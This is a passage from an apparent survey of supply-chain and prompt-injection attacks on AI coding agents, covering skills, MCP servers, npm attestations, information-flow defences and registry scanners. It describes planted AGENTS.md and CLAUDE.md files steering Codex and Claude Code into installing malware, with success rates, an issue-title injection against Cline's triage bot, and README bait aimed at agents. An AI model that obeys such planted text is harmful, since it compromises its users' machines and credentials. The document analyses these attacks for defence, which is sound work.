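TrustProbe's comparison with direct prompts is the closest test, but an installed skill also comes with a label, instructions to follow it, and sometimes different tools, any of which could explain the result. The label alone may have little effect. Ye and colleagues found that role tags hardly affected how a model classified a passage internally. However, they tested broad roles such as "user" and "tool", not named authors, and a model that confuses those two roles might still be influenced by a familiar company's name.

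A source's record may matter as well as its name. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) studies attackers who first publish useful help and later exploit an agent's reliance on it, and one of its experiments varies how often a source has helped before. For a test on the open web, the researchers published only genuine help pages, for 56 programming tasks. An agent that searched for itself found the intended page in 46 cases and used its advice in 43. In the other three, which concerned a company's internal operations, it rejected the advice because it was cautious about external instructions, so it took some account of where text came from. The user had not installed or linked any of these pages, so a search alone was enough to add a new author to those the agent relied on.

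Even if models responded sensibly to authors' names, most agents would not have that information when they needed it. Wang and colleagues searched the code of all 11 agents and found no mechanism for distinguishing whether a command's arguments came from a skill or from the user. Where the software did use the fact that something came from a skill, it did so to grant permission. For example, OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without asking the user.

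## Incidents in which a dependency or reference carried the attack

Incident reports show what has happened to real users, but with far less control over the details than in an experiment. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 involve something that an agent's user had installed, opened or referred to. In two, postmark-mcp and the altered Claude Code extension, ordinary malicious code ran without anyone having to persuade a model. In the react-codeshift, PromptMink and AGENTS.md cases, text pointed agents to a package. The Cline release probably involved both routes.

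### An email server with an extra recipient

People installed postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, to let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial delivery service. Postmark maintains a server of that name on GitHub, but the npm package came from an unrelated developer. According to Koi Security, which disclosed the attack, the developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but even then users depended on someone they hadn't meant to choose.

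Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added a single line of code that blind-copied the developer on every email. Agents kept calling the tool because it still appeared to work normally. A more careful model would not have prevented the leak, and a conventional program using the package would have leaked the same emails.

Koi's software flagged the new version because it behaved differently from earlier ones. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which didn't remove the copies people had already installed.

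The scale of the leak is uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and guessed from this that 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before the removal at a little over 1,643, so the weekly figure can't have lasted long. It is also unclear how much trust the clean versions had earned. Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months, but according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*, the developer first published the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the 15 clean versions look more like preparation for the attack than an honest project that later turned malicious.

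In 2026, a package called codexui-android began stealing Codex login tokens about a month after its release, while its code on GitHub stayed clean, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads*.

### The altered Claude Code extension

Users of the code editor Cursor can install Anthropic's Claude Code as an extension from a marketplace that Cursor runs. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace delivered altered versions of the extension for about 11 hours. Some users probably received one without choosing to install anything that day, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

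The altered versions appeared under Anthropic's verified account. A member of Anthropic's staff said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published. A(x), as defined earlier, therefore included everyone who could upload this extension to the marketplace in Anthropic's name, and users had no way to see that. A full count of sources should include the operator of every registry in the chain, but the list of ten parties behind the release-notes skill omits these operators.

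Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an analysis by Phorion, the security company that found the compromised extension. Someone had added code to the start of the extension's main file, and the rest looked like the standard version. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, sent details of the machine to the attacker, and tried to set up lasting remote access. The attack didn't depend on anything Claude processed or did, so it was a familiar kind of attack on software distribution.

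By 2 November, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained how the attacker got access. The number of victims is unknown. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports Cursor's upper limit of 5,000, but Cursor also said that a key step in setting up remote access would have failed on most machines because it needs administrator rights. Early reports of such incidents can get basic facts wrong. Phorion at first named the wrong marketplace, Open VSX, and the first accounts listed only one of the two altered versions.

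### The Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token, a credential that lets its holder release new versions, to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI, a command-line coding agent. People who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate agent they hadn't asked for. Rizwan (2026) reports in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, that the attacker only changed the version number and added an installation script. The agent program was identical to the previous release. npm ran the script during installation, so the attack on the user's machine used only the code route.

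But an agent on the maintainers' side may have played a part earlier. Since December 2025, Cline had used Claude to sort its GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could post an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while it analysed the text. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that instructions in an issue's title could get Claude to run an attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline's nightly release process reused, and so gain access to the publishing credentials.

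As in the release-notes example, the source is an open issue tracker, but here the maintainers' agent reads it instead of the user's agent. Someone who appears nowhere in Cline's dependency graph could gain the ability to change what all its users install. To count everyone with influence over a package, a user would also have to know which agents its maintainers run and what those agents read.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. The maintainers removed the automated sorting within half an hour and began replacing their credentials, but they deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked eight days later. They released a corrected version about eight hours after the unauthorised one, though Rizwan doesn't say who noticed the problem. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer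 Systems* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations on the same day.

The token probably leaked through an issue title, but this has not been established. Rizwan credits Khan with finding signs of a compromise in the nightly release process, but describes the steps as things an attacker could do and identifies no issue that was used to carry them out. The attacker's identity and purpose are also unknown.

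The script installed whichever version of OpenClaw was latest, so OpenClaw's maintainers, and everyone they depend on, could put code on machines whose owners had never chosen to trust them. Rizwan writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk, which seems to understate the risk a little, although OpenClaw isn't malware and the installation did not start its background service.

### A package name that nobody owned

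A developer might install a skill to modernise an old project built with React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. At least two skills in one public collection told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Aikido Security researcher Eriksen traces the name to a single October 2025 commit that added 47 skills written by a language model. Eriksen thinks the model blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

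A(x) for this package was therefore empty until 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name and published a package with nothing in it. The skills did not change. Anyone who had registered the name first could have supplied the code that agents using those skills were instructed to run.

Eriksen found the name while searching public code and documentation for commands that refer to unpublished packages. By the time he registered it, 237 GitHub repositories contained the reference. Nearly all of them were direct copies of the original collection, and none was a major project. One user had put the reference into more than 30 repositories. Because most of the repositories copied the same mistake, the count is weak evidence of how often skill authors name packages that don't exist.

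Eriksen inferred what agents did from download counts. In his experience, a package that nobody uses gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. The react-codeshift package got about 74 on the first day, followed by 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. He attributes those 12 later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but 12 is a small number, and download counts don't show whether a download came from an agent or from a person who copied the command.

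The llms.txt study mentioned earlier provides better evidence that unowned names can lead to installations. After registering some of the unclaimed names, the researchers published packages that contacted the researchers when installed. According to TechRadar, the first contact came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

Eriksen's first-day figure is also a reason to doubt the download count for postmark-mcp. If each of its first 16 versions had 60 to 100 automatic downloads, these would account for 960 to 1,600 of the 1,643, so the number of people whose emails leaked could be very small.

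### Documentation as bait

Claude Opus helped write openpaw-graveyard, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. On 28 February 2026, a commit that names Claude as co-author added the package `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. The package contained no malicious code, but it depended on `@validate-sdk/v2`, which stole passwords and other secrets from the machine it ran on. For anyone who then installed the trading agent, the malicious package was a dependency of a dependency.

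Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, attributes both packages to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, calls the campaign PromptMink and counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months.

The bait package was clean until version 1.0.2, which added its first malicious dependency. Because the malicious code was in a separate package, the attackers could replace it without losing the bait's name and record. When npm removed an earlier malicious package on 7 October 2025, they published the same code under a new name that day and soon made the bait depend on it. One group controlled both packages, but the extra link hid the source of the attack because, in the dependency graph, the bait appeared to rely on somebody else's package.

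The attackers wrote README files praising how well each package does its job. Pezo argues that they were targeting coding agents looking for a package to fit a task. Most experiments plant commands for the agent to follow, but these files don't need any. They describe the package as a good choice, just as honest documentation does, and leave the model to decide whether to use it. A filter that looks for misplaced instructions would probably miss them.

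ReversingLabs had been detecting the malicious packages since September 2025 and found two cases in which agents appear to have used the bait. One was openpaw-graveyard, and the other was a bot named Zora, which wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that the package had a function it needed.

Pezo's evidence doesn't establish how much the documentation mattered. At one point he writes that the real targets "might have been" coding agents, but elsewhere he treats this as settled and claims that the group's packages fooled agents more successfully than they fooled people. Two examples can't support that comparison, because he doesn't say how many human developers installed the packages or how many agents passed them over. The co-author line also doesn't show that Claude chose the package, since a person may have asked for it by name. To test the documentation's effect, someone would have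 to give agents the same task with plain and boastful versions of the README and compare their choices.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, a customer of Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, had the coding agent Codex working in the Downloads folder. The customer had chosen the folder, but there was an AGENTS.md file in it that nobody remembered putting there. The file looked like engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for Codex to configure an MCP server chosen by the attacker and to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Codex tried to install the package, and Forever's software stopped it.

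Nobody knows who wrote the file or how it got there. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers assume that a browser saved it from a website. Websites can trigger a download without a click, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that journalists at Bleeping Computer confirmed this with a harmless file. Their test doesn't show that it happened on this machine.

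Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then ran their own tests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* gives three rates, each of which measures something different:

| Agent | File | What the agent did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The attacker's AGENTS.md, usually with a harmless program in place of the malicious one | Ran the program | Over 90% |
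| Claude Code | A CLAUDE.md by the researchers | Changed a setting so that its requests went to their server | About 50% |
| Claude Code | The same CLAUDE.md approach, with a request to start a helper agent | Ran the researchers' code in the same session | About 20% |

Changing the setting is serious even if no code runs immediately. Each request carries the user's login token, which was enough for the researchers to take over the account. The next time Claude Code starts in that folder, the researchers' server can also answer in place of the model and send Claude Code commands.

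The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the table is not a fair ranking of the two products because the files and goals differed. Help Net Security does not report the number of attempts or which models the agents used. The Codex rate applies only in a folder that Codex trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. Codex followed a 13-kilobyte document written in a dull, professional tone but refused a short request to install a package. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the success of planted text depends heavily on its style.

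The change to Codex's settings applies to the whole computer, so every later session loads the attacker's server. One stray file therefore becomes a content source for unrelated projects.

OpenAI and Anthropic could each make their agent ask before following an unfamiliar instruction file in the Downloads folder. Claude Code already asks before it loads certain imports from outside a project. Weizman and Samet are therefore too lenient when they argue that the companies have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended.

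About half of Forever's customers run an agent in their Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started from that folder. Forever monitors agents, so its customers may use them more heavily than other people do. Neither figure measures how many Downloads folders contain a hostile file.

### What case reports cannot show

Six cases can't establish how common such attacks are. Nobody knows how many comparable installations were safe, and the cases are known only because someone noticed and reported them. Many of the finders sell security products, which gives them a motive to publicise dramatic cases and prefer high estimates, as Koi's figures for postmark-mcp illustrate. That motive is no reason to doubt that the packages and files existed.

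Attacks stayed hidden for widely varying lengths of time. The altered extension and the Cline release each lasted less than half a day, but both involved well-known products with many users. According to Forever, the campaign behind function-color went unnoticed for about two years. An average over known cases would leave out attacks that are still hidden, which may be the longest.

Attacks that work through text alone are probably the most likely to escape notice. In the three cases where text pointed agents to something dangerous, the discovery depended on a package. Eriksen searched for package names, ReversingLabs detected malicious packages and then looked for their users, and Forever noticed the AGENTS.md file because an agent tried to install something. If that file had told the agent to favour one supplier or to leave a warning out of a summary, there would have been no package to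 block. The lack of text-only attacks in the public record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

None of the six cases involves hostile text from an independent author several references below an installed skill. PromptMink had the clearest chain, but one group controlled both of its hostile packages, and the chain ended in code rather than text. Attackers may have little need for long text chains while they can reach the item the user installs directly, by copying a name or stealing a token. Such attacks may also have happened without anyone tracing the agent's behaviour back that far.

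## Provenance records and what they prove

The people who installed postmark-mcp mistook a stranger's copy for Postmark's own server. A provenance record, which states who produced an item, from what and how, could have helped them notice. Package registries now attach such records to some releases as attestations, signed statements that a program can check. Skills and web pages rarely come with anything comparable. Once a text is in the model's context, tracing its origin requires a different technique.

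### How a build attestation works

On npm, the process combines the work of three projects. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain and how well the build system must protect it. The in-toto project defines the format of the statement, and Sigstore handles the signing. Maintainers usually get all this through trusted publishing, which, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), adds the record automatically. Suppose the maintainers of the package in the release-notes example publish a new version from GitHub:

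1. Beforehand, they tell npm which repository may publish the package and which workflow file in it. A workflow is a list of commands that GitHub runs on its own machines.
2. When the workflow starts, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow builds the package and calculates its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
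4. The publishing software writes an in-toto statement that links this hash to the repository, commit, workflow and build service.
5. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the identity token and issues a certificate for a temporary key. The software signs the statement with that key, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log.
6. npm compares the token with the maintainers' settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

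To check a release, an installer hashes the downloaded file, compares the result with the hash in the statement, and verifies the signature and certificate. If these checks pass, someone using this workflow's identity signed the statement for this exact file. The user still has to decide whether it is the right workflow in the right repository. A valid attestation for postmark-mcp would have named the unrelated developer's repository, which would have helped only users who knew where Postmark keeps its code.

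PyPI now displays these records on a project's page. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes two types of attestation. One identifies the publisher that uploaded a file, and the other links the file to its source commit, build platform and build instructions. A missing attestation proves little, because many older releases and many projects that haven't set up trusted publishing have none. But PyPI warns users when a project stops providing attestations, or when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than before. These warnings are useful because ordinary tokens often still work after a project sets up trusted publishing. According to npm's documentation, its registry accepts releases made with ordinary tokens as well as those from the approved workflow, so a thief with a forgotten token could publish without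 any attestation.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries. Each package received two, according to GitLab's advisory. The malicious code was part of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm named after the one described earlier. Mini Shai-Hulud went on to infect more than 170 packages.

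SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how these releases carried valid attestations. One of TanStack's workflows ran outsiders' proposed code with the project's own privileges. The attackers used it to leave tampered files in a cache, and the release workflow later loaded them. The attackers' code then read the release workflow's identity token from memory and published the packages directly. Each attestation named the correct repository, workflow and build service. The token's theft contradicts npm's documentation, which said such tokens "cannot be extracted or reused" in a copy that predates changes made in October.

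Sources disagree about how strong these attestations were. The security company StepSecurity said they met SLSA's Build Level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA's maintainers reply that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from tampering with each other's caches or accessing its signing secrets. The maintainers have an interest in defending their standard, but the attack depended on exactly what Level 3 forbids, so they seem right that a Level 3 system would have stopped it.

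Later attackers did not need to break into the build. On 4 August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and pushed malicious code to the project's main branch. The project's real workflow then built and signed it, according to the SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. Later that month, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

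Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* summarises an analysis by the security company CloudSEK of a September attack on an MCP server, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. CloudSEK found that someone had used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The attacker edited the release workflow and published a version containing a hidden loader, a small program that fetches further malicious code. The loader ran whenever someone started the server. The attestation correctly identifies the attacker's own commit. Level 3 would have made no difference, because a perfectly isolated build service would still have built that commit.

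In these cases, A(x), the set of people who can change an item, also includes people without publishing rights on npm. With trusted publishing, anyone who can push code to the right branch may be able to publish, even without an npm account. GitHub announced in June 2026 that npm would make high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. This protects npm accounts, but the keyv attacker came in through GitHub.

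### What other checks could add

Some of the evidence missing from the attestations was available elsewhere. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA's maintainers point out that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught them. They say standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run failed. In the dforge case, CloudSEK recommends an alert for edits to a release workflow, because the attacker edited the workflow 14 minutes before it could publish on its own.

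An independent party can also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, a clean rebuild of a TanStack package would have differed from the published one, but a rebuild of the dforge release would have matched because the malicious line was in the source.

Sometimes a provenance record contains a sign that a release is malicious. On 21 October 2026, attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program for calling language models from different companies. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that build records for its container image named the source repository as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that compares the name with the expected one would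 reject it.

LiteLLM's release also needed a second person's approval. The attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to start the release, another to approve it, and a third to delete the workflow records. The company believes that all the login tokens came from the logs of a single internal server. The earlier AND node calculation assumed that the two maintainers would be compromised independently, which was not the case here.

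An attestation also covers only one item. PromptMink's bait package could have carried a valid attestation even though it depended on a malicious package. In the release-notes example, each of the four packages would need its own attestation, and the skills, the documentation page and the issue tracker would still have none. SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that few organisations can check every attestation in a dependency graph. They suggest that a trusted verifier could do so and publish a signed summary, which would save work but add another party the user has to trust.

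### A publishing right tied to a name

The npm flaw that became public in October 2026 concerned the first step, where maintainers name the repository that may publish. npm stored the repository's name, such as `owner/repo`. GitHub's identity token also includes permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm didn't check them. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything.

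Researchers at Bloom Security found the flaw and tested it from start to finish on their own package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that they counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million monthly downloads in total. That is an average of several hundred per package, far fewer than keyv. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

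The exposure was narrower than that report suggests. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), an attack worked only on packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but had not yet published a version from the named repository, because npm bound the setting to the permanent number after the first such release.

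A release made this way would have carried a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that an attestation names the project's expected repository. This works if the project has moved and the user knows its new address, but a user who still expects the old address would see a match, because the attacker's repository has the same name as the abandoned one. Comparing the permanent numbers would be a better check, although the user needs a trustworthy earlier record to compare them with. The abandoned repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues found had the same weakness.

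GitHub already knew that recycled names were a problem when Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add permanent numbers to the part of the token that cloud services use to recognise a workflow, so that a name's new owner could not inherit the old owner's access. GitHub announced the npm fix on 2 October, and an unused publishing setting now expires after 48 hours. Bloom says that npm's equivalent for GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

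Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous, because they install packages that nobody has looked at. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026) adds in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This is evidence that agents try to install such packages, but it doesn't show that any agent installed malicious code through the flaw, because an exposed package isn't necessarily a hijacked one.

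### Why an agent's sources are hard to list

Checking an item's provenance requires knowing that the item is in the chain. JavaScript projects declare their packages in a standard file, `package.json`, but applications that use MCP servers have no standard file for listing their servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* examined 1,723 of these applications on GitHub, all with at least ten stars. In 85.2%, the list of servers is in a file, but the filenames vary so much that searching for the most common one would find the list in only about 26% of the applications.

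Even a single application can keep its list of servers in more than one place. ChatMCP, for example, stores the list in a file on desktop computers and phones but in the browser's storage on the web. An audit of the file on someone's laptop would therefore not show which servers that person uses in a browser.

A configured server is one that the agent could use. In 37.2% of the applications, the user must approve a tool call before it runs. In the other 62.8%, the model can call any enabled tool without approval, so these applications trust every enabled server in the sense defined at the start. An investigator could check the logs to find out which servers an agent did use, since 90.8% of the applications record at least part of what happens when a tool runs. But a log of calls to an issue tracker might not identify the people who wrote the issues.

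More detailed logs would help with that but can be dangerous to keep. LiteLLM found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub login token in the body of a response, so a server that logs complete responses may store the token. The company thinks the October attacker found its engineers' tokens in this kind of log.

Skills can record such a list in Jia and colleagues' bill-of-materials format, but someone still has to find the entries. Copying makes this harder because marketplaces show an original skill and its altered copies as separate skills. A copy may not name the original author, even though that author's text reaches the agent. If the original author later fixes a flaw, the copy stays unchanged until the person who made it notices.

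Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillTrace*, describe a tool for finding such copies. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built ProbeID.) SkillTrace compares two skills on their wording, their code, and their operation, which covers what triggers the skill, the order of its steps, and the tools and files it uses. It divides each similarity by a threshold, set using independently written skills that do the same job, and takes the highest result:

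z = max(s₁/τ₁, s₂/τ₂, s₃/τ₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the similarities in wording, code and operation, and τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are their thresholds. By default, SkillTrace flags a pair if z is at least 1. Suppose somebody rewrites every sentence and script of the changelog skill but keeps its procedure. The similarities might be 0.20, 0.10 and 0.72, with thresholds of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60. The ratios are then 0.40, 0.25 and 1.20, so SkillTrace flags the pair and reports similarity in operation as the evidence. A tool that averaged the three ratios would probably miss the match.

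SkillTrace had an F1 score of 0.898 in a test on 820 altered copies of 100 marketplace skills and 751 pairs that were not copies. The researchers made the altered copies for the test, and people who copy skills in practice may change them in other ways. Copies made up about half of the test but would be rare among all possible pairs in a registry. Chen and colleagues then audited 36,446 public skills, which form about 664 million pairs. A tool that compared every pair and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them would produce more than 600,000 false matches. The researchers present SkillTrace's output as a queue for human reviewers, which seems the right use for it.

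SkillTrace compares only the contents of the two skills, so a reviewer would need other evidence, such as commit dates, to decide which came first. Commit dates can mislead if the original author published somewhere else. SkillTrace can therefore suggest an undeclared source, but a signed record would be much stronger evidence of who wrote the text.

### Labels that follow text inside the agent

An attestation is of little use after the model has read a text, because the signature covers a file and the model produces something new. Information-flow control, introduced earlier, tries to continue the record inside the agent by giving every output the combined label of its inputs. A system can keep up to three things in the label, each with its own rule:

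- The sources of the output are the union of the inputs' sources.
- The output is only as trusted as its least trusted input.
- Only people allowed to read every input may read the output, so the permitted readers are the intersection of the inputs' readers.

Suppose the release-notes agent works for a team with a private code repository and a public issue tracker:

| Text | Sources | Trusted | Who may read it |
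|---|---|---|---|
| Request to send notes to the team's mailing list | User | Yes | Team |
| Private commit history | Team | Yes | Team |
| Issue on the public tracker | Stranger | No | Anyone |
| Draft notes based on all three | User, team, stranger | No | Team |

Before the agent sends anything, the software applies two rules. The recipient must come from trusted text, and every recipient must be allowed to read the contents. Sending the draft to the mailing list in the user's request passes both. If the stranger's issue contains an instruction to send the notes elsewhere, the first rule blocks that address. If the user wants to put the notes on a public website, the second rule blocks it because the draft uses information from private commits. Publishing release notes is ordinary, so someone would have to approve an exception.

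The example assumes that the software can trace where the recipient's address came from. If one model reads all three texts and then writes the whole command, the combining rule makes the entire command untrusted, including an address copied correctly from the user, so the agent can't send the notes. Labels are practical only if the system keeps untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the actions.

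*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The other extracts values, such as an issue's title, from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks the rules before every tool call. A stranger's issue can supply a misleading title but can't add a step to the program.

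FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets its main model keep planning during the task. It stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second model answer a limited question about it. If the main model reads the text itself, FIDES labels the model's context untrusted, and its rules may block later actions.

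In tests, CaMeL's security guarantees moderately reduced the number of tasks an agent completed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. These figures come from 2025 models, and the reduction for other work depends heavily on how often the agent must choose its next step based on something it has just read.

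The planning model nearly always has to read a skill to use it, so hiding the skill from the model would make it useless. The system has to treat the skill's text as trusted, perhaps because the user installed it. Provenance labels and dependency graphs don't record how much authority the user meant to pass on, so they don't show whether that trust extends to a changelog skill that the installed skill depends on.

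### When one summary has many authors

The combining rule is least practical when a model summarises. If the agent condenses 29 passages from the team and one from a stranger into a single paragraph, the whole paragraph becomes untrusted, even if the stranger's passage only reported a spelling mistake. Labelling each sentence separately doesn't solve this, because the stranger's passage may have affected what the model left out of any sentence. The leave-one-out tests described earlier could estimate that passage's influence, but not reliably enough for a guarantee.

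One way to limit the problem is to have the second model choose from a fixed set of answers instead of writing a summary. If it can answer only "major", "minor" or "patch" when asked what kind of release this is, the stranger can influence at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information. That leaves no room for a planted command, but the answer is still untrusted, and the stranger might get the agent to number the release 3.0 instead of 2.5. A system could reasonably accept that risk for a version number, though probably not for choosing who receives a payment. The method can't produce the release notes, which have to be free text.

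Similarly, none of CaMeL's rules stops a summary from reaching the user when a stranger's text has made it misleading without changing any action or recipient. If the application displays the label, the user can at least see that a stranger contributed.

Labels also have to be correct when the text arrives. An issue tracker could attach each author's name, but a relay that returns 30 messages as one block of text forces the agent to give them all the same label. Someone who posts from a stolen maintainer account gets the maintainer's label, just as the dforge attacker got a valid attestation. Labels can also be lost between sessions. If an agent writes its summary to a project file without saving the label, the next session may load a stranger's words as the team's own.

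Most people's agents probably don't have this problem yet. The agents in the TrustProbe study kept no such labels, and they used a skill's origin only to grant permission, if they used it at all.

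## What review can and cannot catch

A valid attestation identifies who built an item, but somebody still has to read the item to find out what it will do. A registry can review a skill or server before publishing it, but normally examines the item without its dependency chain. An organisation can review the item before its staff install it, and can examine the whole chain if it has a list of the dependencies. A user can review an action when an agent asks permission to take it, but sees a command, usually with no sign of which author suggested it.

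### Admission to a registry

Nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious trial entry, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, also from OX, adds that the nine did no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry. Neither summary gives the outcome at the eleventh marketplace. OX sells security products, and one trial entry is a small test, but nine acceptances make it hard to believe that most marketplaces review what they list.

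Some registries don't inspect code at all, so an acceptance doesn't necessarily mean that a check failed. The official MCP Registry, which Kraishan and Bharti studied, makes publishers prove that they control the GitHub account or domain in a server's name. It leaves code scanning to others, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the publishing rules, also lists a check that the publisher owns the package. In 2025, before the registry opened, one of the people building it told Socket that they would postpone source-code scanning and defences against hostile tool descriptions until after the first version.

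These checks deal with impersonation. They would have required the developer of postmark-mcp to list the server under a name tied to their own account, but would not have caught the line of code that copied every email. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* provides for removing malware, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. Removal only marks an entry as deleted, and each marketplace that copied the entry decides whether to drop it.

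Some skill registries do more. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, found that ClawHub, skills.sh and skillmd.com each run three scanners, while SkillsMP, which now indexes over four million skill files, runs none. Registries that run scanners may still not act on the results. NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills in the study's sample, so a registry that followed its recommendations would lose nearly half its catalogue. Listings may also show a review status, but *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, warns that this status doesn't mean a person inspected the skill.

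### How far the scanners agree

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills that ClawHub held at the end of May 2026:

| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and addresses with a bad reputation | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.6% |
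| SkillSpector | Risky instructions and excessive powers | 32,856 | 48.7% |

The three scanners flagged 35,600 skills between them, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. All three agreed on 468. Koc and colleagues also report that no two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined flags.

Much of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags so many skills, including 91% of those that only one scanner flagged. The 10.4% figure is the overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis. Since SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills, the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of them. The disagreement is clearer between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, out of 9,073 that either one flagged.

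None of this shows which scanner is right. The only verdicts in the data come from ClawHub's automated review, which uses a language model that takes the three scanners' results and other information as input. The review classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, SkillSpector had flagged 14, and 50 had no flag from any scanner. Because VirusTotal's results were part of the model's input, the model's agreement with them is weak evidence that they were correct. Koc and colleagues write that the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners, but they can't know that without human verdicts. They work for the foundation behind ClawHub and for NVIDIA, so they have some interest in the answer.

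### Misses and false alarms

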